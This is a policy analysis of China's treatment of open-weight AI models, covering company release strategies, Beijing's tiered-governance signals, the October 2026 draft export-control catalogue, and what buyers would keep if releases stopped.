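Earlier in 2026, Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the reason was commercial. Unlike China's start-ups, Alibaba has a cloud business big enough to serve customers itself and sell them other services. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports from January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top "Max" models, but it now wants a share of outside hosts' revenue, as Moonshot does.

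Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, and the company began releasing weights after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. Li Zixuan, Z.ai's director of product, also said that Americans would not buy from a Chinese company that sold only an API. If Z.ai publishes weights to win attention and trust, it will have less reason to do so once it has both. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed.

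A developer may also be unable to get enough chips, in which case it will release fewer strong models, whatever it or its government wants. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. That is much longer than the lag of a few months on benchmarks.

### Beijing's signals in July

Reuters reported in early July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks included models the companies had not yet released. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as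 a national security offence.

Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some foreign observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, but Webster thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech. Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase about open source is also older than today's language models. It comes from a 2017 government plan, where it meant sharing technical advances in general.

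Chinese legal scholars had been working on an answer they call tiered governance. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels at a roundtable held by a branch of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic, general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would, in principle, stay closed.

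Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Nearly every strong model now available could help find such weaknesses, so the list would cover it. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the public, which Cheung and Wang see as one sign that it was gaining support.

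### Why Beijing has allowed it so far

The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, as Webster points out, so officials must have thought the risk acceptable. Cheung and Wang say this is partly because ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. That gives the government good reason to want the weights but little reason to allow their public release, since Alibaba could give its weights to the army privately.

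A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights makes little difference, because few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and the United States already has better models. But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware, and AISI's hacking tests on GLM-5.2 were cheap to run.

Webster considers several events that could change officials' minds. He doubts that dissidents using open models would change them, since people in China have to verify their identity to get online and the state watches the platforms that reach large audiences. He thinks a serious cyberattack is more likely to, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for it. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change their minds, although officials could respond by requiring safer training instead of banning release.

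Webster also suggests that Chinese officials feel they can wait, because American developers have stronger models and will probably run into new dangers first. He wrote in August and assumed an American lead of roughly six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since cut that lead to about three months on one index, so Beijing would have less warning than he supposed.

### The draft export rules

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the proposed additions concern AI, according to Announcement No. 48 in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

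The draft reportedly restricts a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations of computing to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it places near the top of a performance ranking, reportedly in the first ten.

"Restricted" is much milder than "prohibited" because companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules, as Chinese analysts stressed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The table combines examples from Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

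| Treatment in the draft | AI examples | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; access through an API, app or website | Carry on without a licence |
| Restricted | Large models that meet one of the three tests; AI-assisted discovery of security flaws | Export with a licence, which would be automatic for open-source release |
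| Prohibited | Generating malicious code with AI; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure | Not export |

The automatic licence matters most for open models. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies that open-source their AI technology would basically be able to export it as soon as they reported it. The same treatment would apply to a Chinese company that runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad. Installing a restricted model for a foreign customer would count as a technology export and would not automatically get this treatment.

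The spokesperson presented the draft as encouragement for open source and described the easier licences as a form of tiered management, in an interview carried by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft looks like Chen's three levels with a less strict middle level. But it would make a strong model slightly easier to sell as a closed service than to publish, since selling API access needs no licence. And once companies have to report each release, officials can delay licences or start refusing them without a new law. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American security think tank, saw the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

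The ban on technology for generating malicious code could matter more than the size limit. It might cover only tools designed to write malware, but a broad reading could also include general models that write malware well on request, as the strongest open models increasingly can. The spokesperson's promise of easy licences would not help then, because nobody can get a licence to export a prohibited technology.

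### Which models the draft would catch

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit. In July, *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), published on the *People's Daily* website 人民网, praised it as the world's largest open model and a new step for Chinese AI. Three months later, its size would have been grounds for control. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is also over the limit, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a blog post on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 are under it, at 1.6 trillion each.

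K3 probably would not meet the computing test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so its training would reach the limit after

10^26 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Moonshot may have trained K3 on more, and the rule of thumb leaves out some later training, but K3 would need several times as much text as Inkling. The size test is therefore the stricter one for models built like K3, which have a huge number of parameters but use few of them at once.

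Size is also the easiest test to get around, because a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and put more effort into training. The ranking test would then apply to the model if it performed well enough. K3 would have met that test too when it came out, since independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's note. It is less clear whether V4 Pro would meet it. That would depend on which ranking the ministries used, and on whether ten versions of three companies' models could fill all ten places.

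The draft rules would not affect the weights of K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, which are already public, but would apply to their successors. The blog post on 东方财富网 repeats a rumour that Z.ai's next flagship will have between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion parameters. If the rumour is true, the restricted category would soon include the main models of at least three of China's leading open developers.

### What is already in force

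Companies must now register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the technologies listed in the draft. This duty took effect the day the draft came out and lasts until the final catalogue replaces it. It covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of it to a foreign company, including exports that were already under way. Registering means giving the ministry information, whereas the licences in the draft would require its approval.

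The form has fields for the recipient of the technology, the recipient's country, the purpose and the approximate price. These suit a contract with a named buyer, but a company that puts weights on Hugging Face doesn't know who will download them and charges nothing. The announcement doesn't list open release among the cases that require registration. However, an open licence does let foreigners use the technology, and the ministry can add cases by notice.

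The registration duty has not stopped the strongest releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, nineteen days after registration began. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The public comment period ended on November 15. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the three tests and the licences are still proposals, while the registration duty continues. The lack of news may not mean much, since the ministries set no date for a decision.

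### How far American releases could fill the gap

If Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights on December 3, people who already had K3.1 Pro would have kept a model 93 days behind the best closed one. For new releases, they would have had to rely on American companies, whose best open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 84-day difference is a rough measure of the loss to the open frontier. Buyers could tolerate that loss, provided American companies kept releasing models as good as Ergo.

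Meta did more than any other American company to establish open models, but it kept its 2026 model Muse Spark private and has since returned to open weights. It has now reversed its policy twice and could do so again. It also withholds the training data behind its Llama models.

OpenAI lets people do almost anything with its two gpt-oss models, but it withheld the training data and code. Two days after releasing them, it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. OpenAI makes its money from closed models, so it has little reason to release an open model that competes with its best.

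Nvidia's motive, selling chips, looks steadier. It publishes the weights, training methods and much of the data for its Nemotron 3 models, and holds back data it has no right to redistribute. Amazon, like Alibaba, can use a free model to attract cloud customers. Alibaba's experience with Qwen 3.6 suggests that this motive is less reliable, since a company with its own cloud can also decide it would earn more as the only seller.

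Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes OLMo, publishes almost everything behind it, including the data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. If Ai2 closed, another laboratory could pick up its work from the beginning. For now, though, the supply of open models is most secure for the weakest ones. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3, and cannot replace it for difficult work.

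More funding could change that, and both the ATOM Project and the House committees have asked for it. A government that funds open models could also require recipients to publish enough for others to continue the work. That requirement would protect buyers better than a promise of future releases, which a company can drop when its strategy changes.

### What buyers keep if releases stop

Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks in June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all customers because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off a company's access to K3.1 Pro in this way if the company runs the model on its own machines.

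Weights already released would keep working as before, which is enough for many jobs. A model that sorts support tickets or summarises calls doesn't get worse when a better one comes out. Its knowledge becomes dated, but a company can give it current documents. Customers who rent the model from a host are less secure, because the host may drop it when demand falls. They would then have to find another host or buy hardware.

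Companies that use models for harder work would lose more. If K3.1 Pro is three months behind closed models in the length of tasks it can handle, Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(3/5.5) = 1.5 times as long. After a year without new open releases, closed models could handle tasks 2^(15/5.5) = 6.6 times as long. Companies with closed coding agents could then hand over projects that competitors using open models would still have to break into small pieces.

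That calculation assumes nobody improves the old weights, which is too pessimistic. An American company with enough money could train K3.1 Pro further, as Z.ai did with the base of GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3. Such improvements would slow the decline for a while, but eventually someone would have to pay to train a better base model.

Buyers would also lose some bargaining power, because threatening to switch to an open model that is 15 months out of date would put little pressure on a closed supplier.

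### Decisions to watch

The final version of China's catalogue should show whether the automatic licence for open-source release remains, which ranking the ministries will use, and whether the ban on generating malicious code covers general models. If the licence remains and the ban is narrow, the rules will add some paperwork to open release. If the ban covers strong general models, Chinese developers will stop releasing their best weights, even if officials say they support open source.

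The first sign of trouble for open releases may be a longer gap between a model's API launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after it opened the API. If Moonshot or Alibaba waited several months with its next flagship, either the company would be choosing to earn more from its API first or officials would be taking longer to approve the release. Comparing the two companies would help show which, because slower approvals should delay both, while a change of business strategy could affect only one.

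A company committed to open weights will keep releasing them even when its model is good enough to sell. In the United States, the next test of that commitment is whether Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo's successor and whether Meta publishes those of its strongest model rather than a smaller one.
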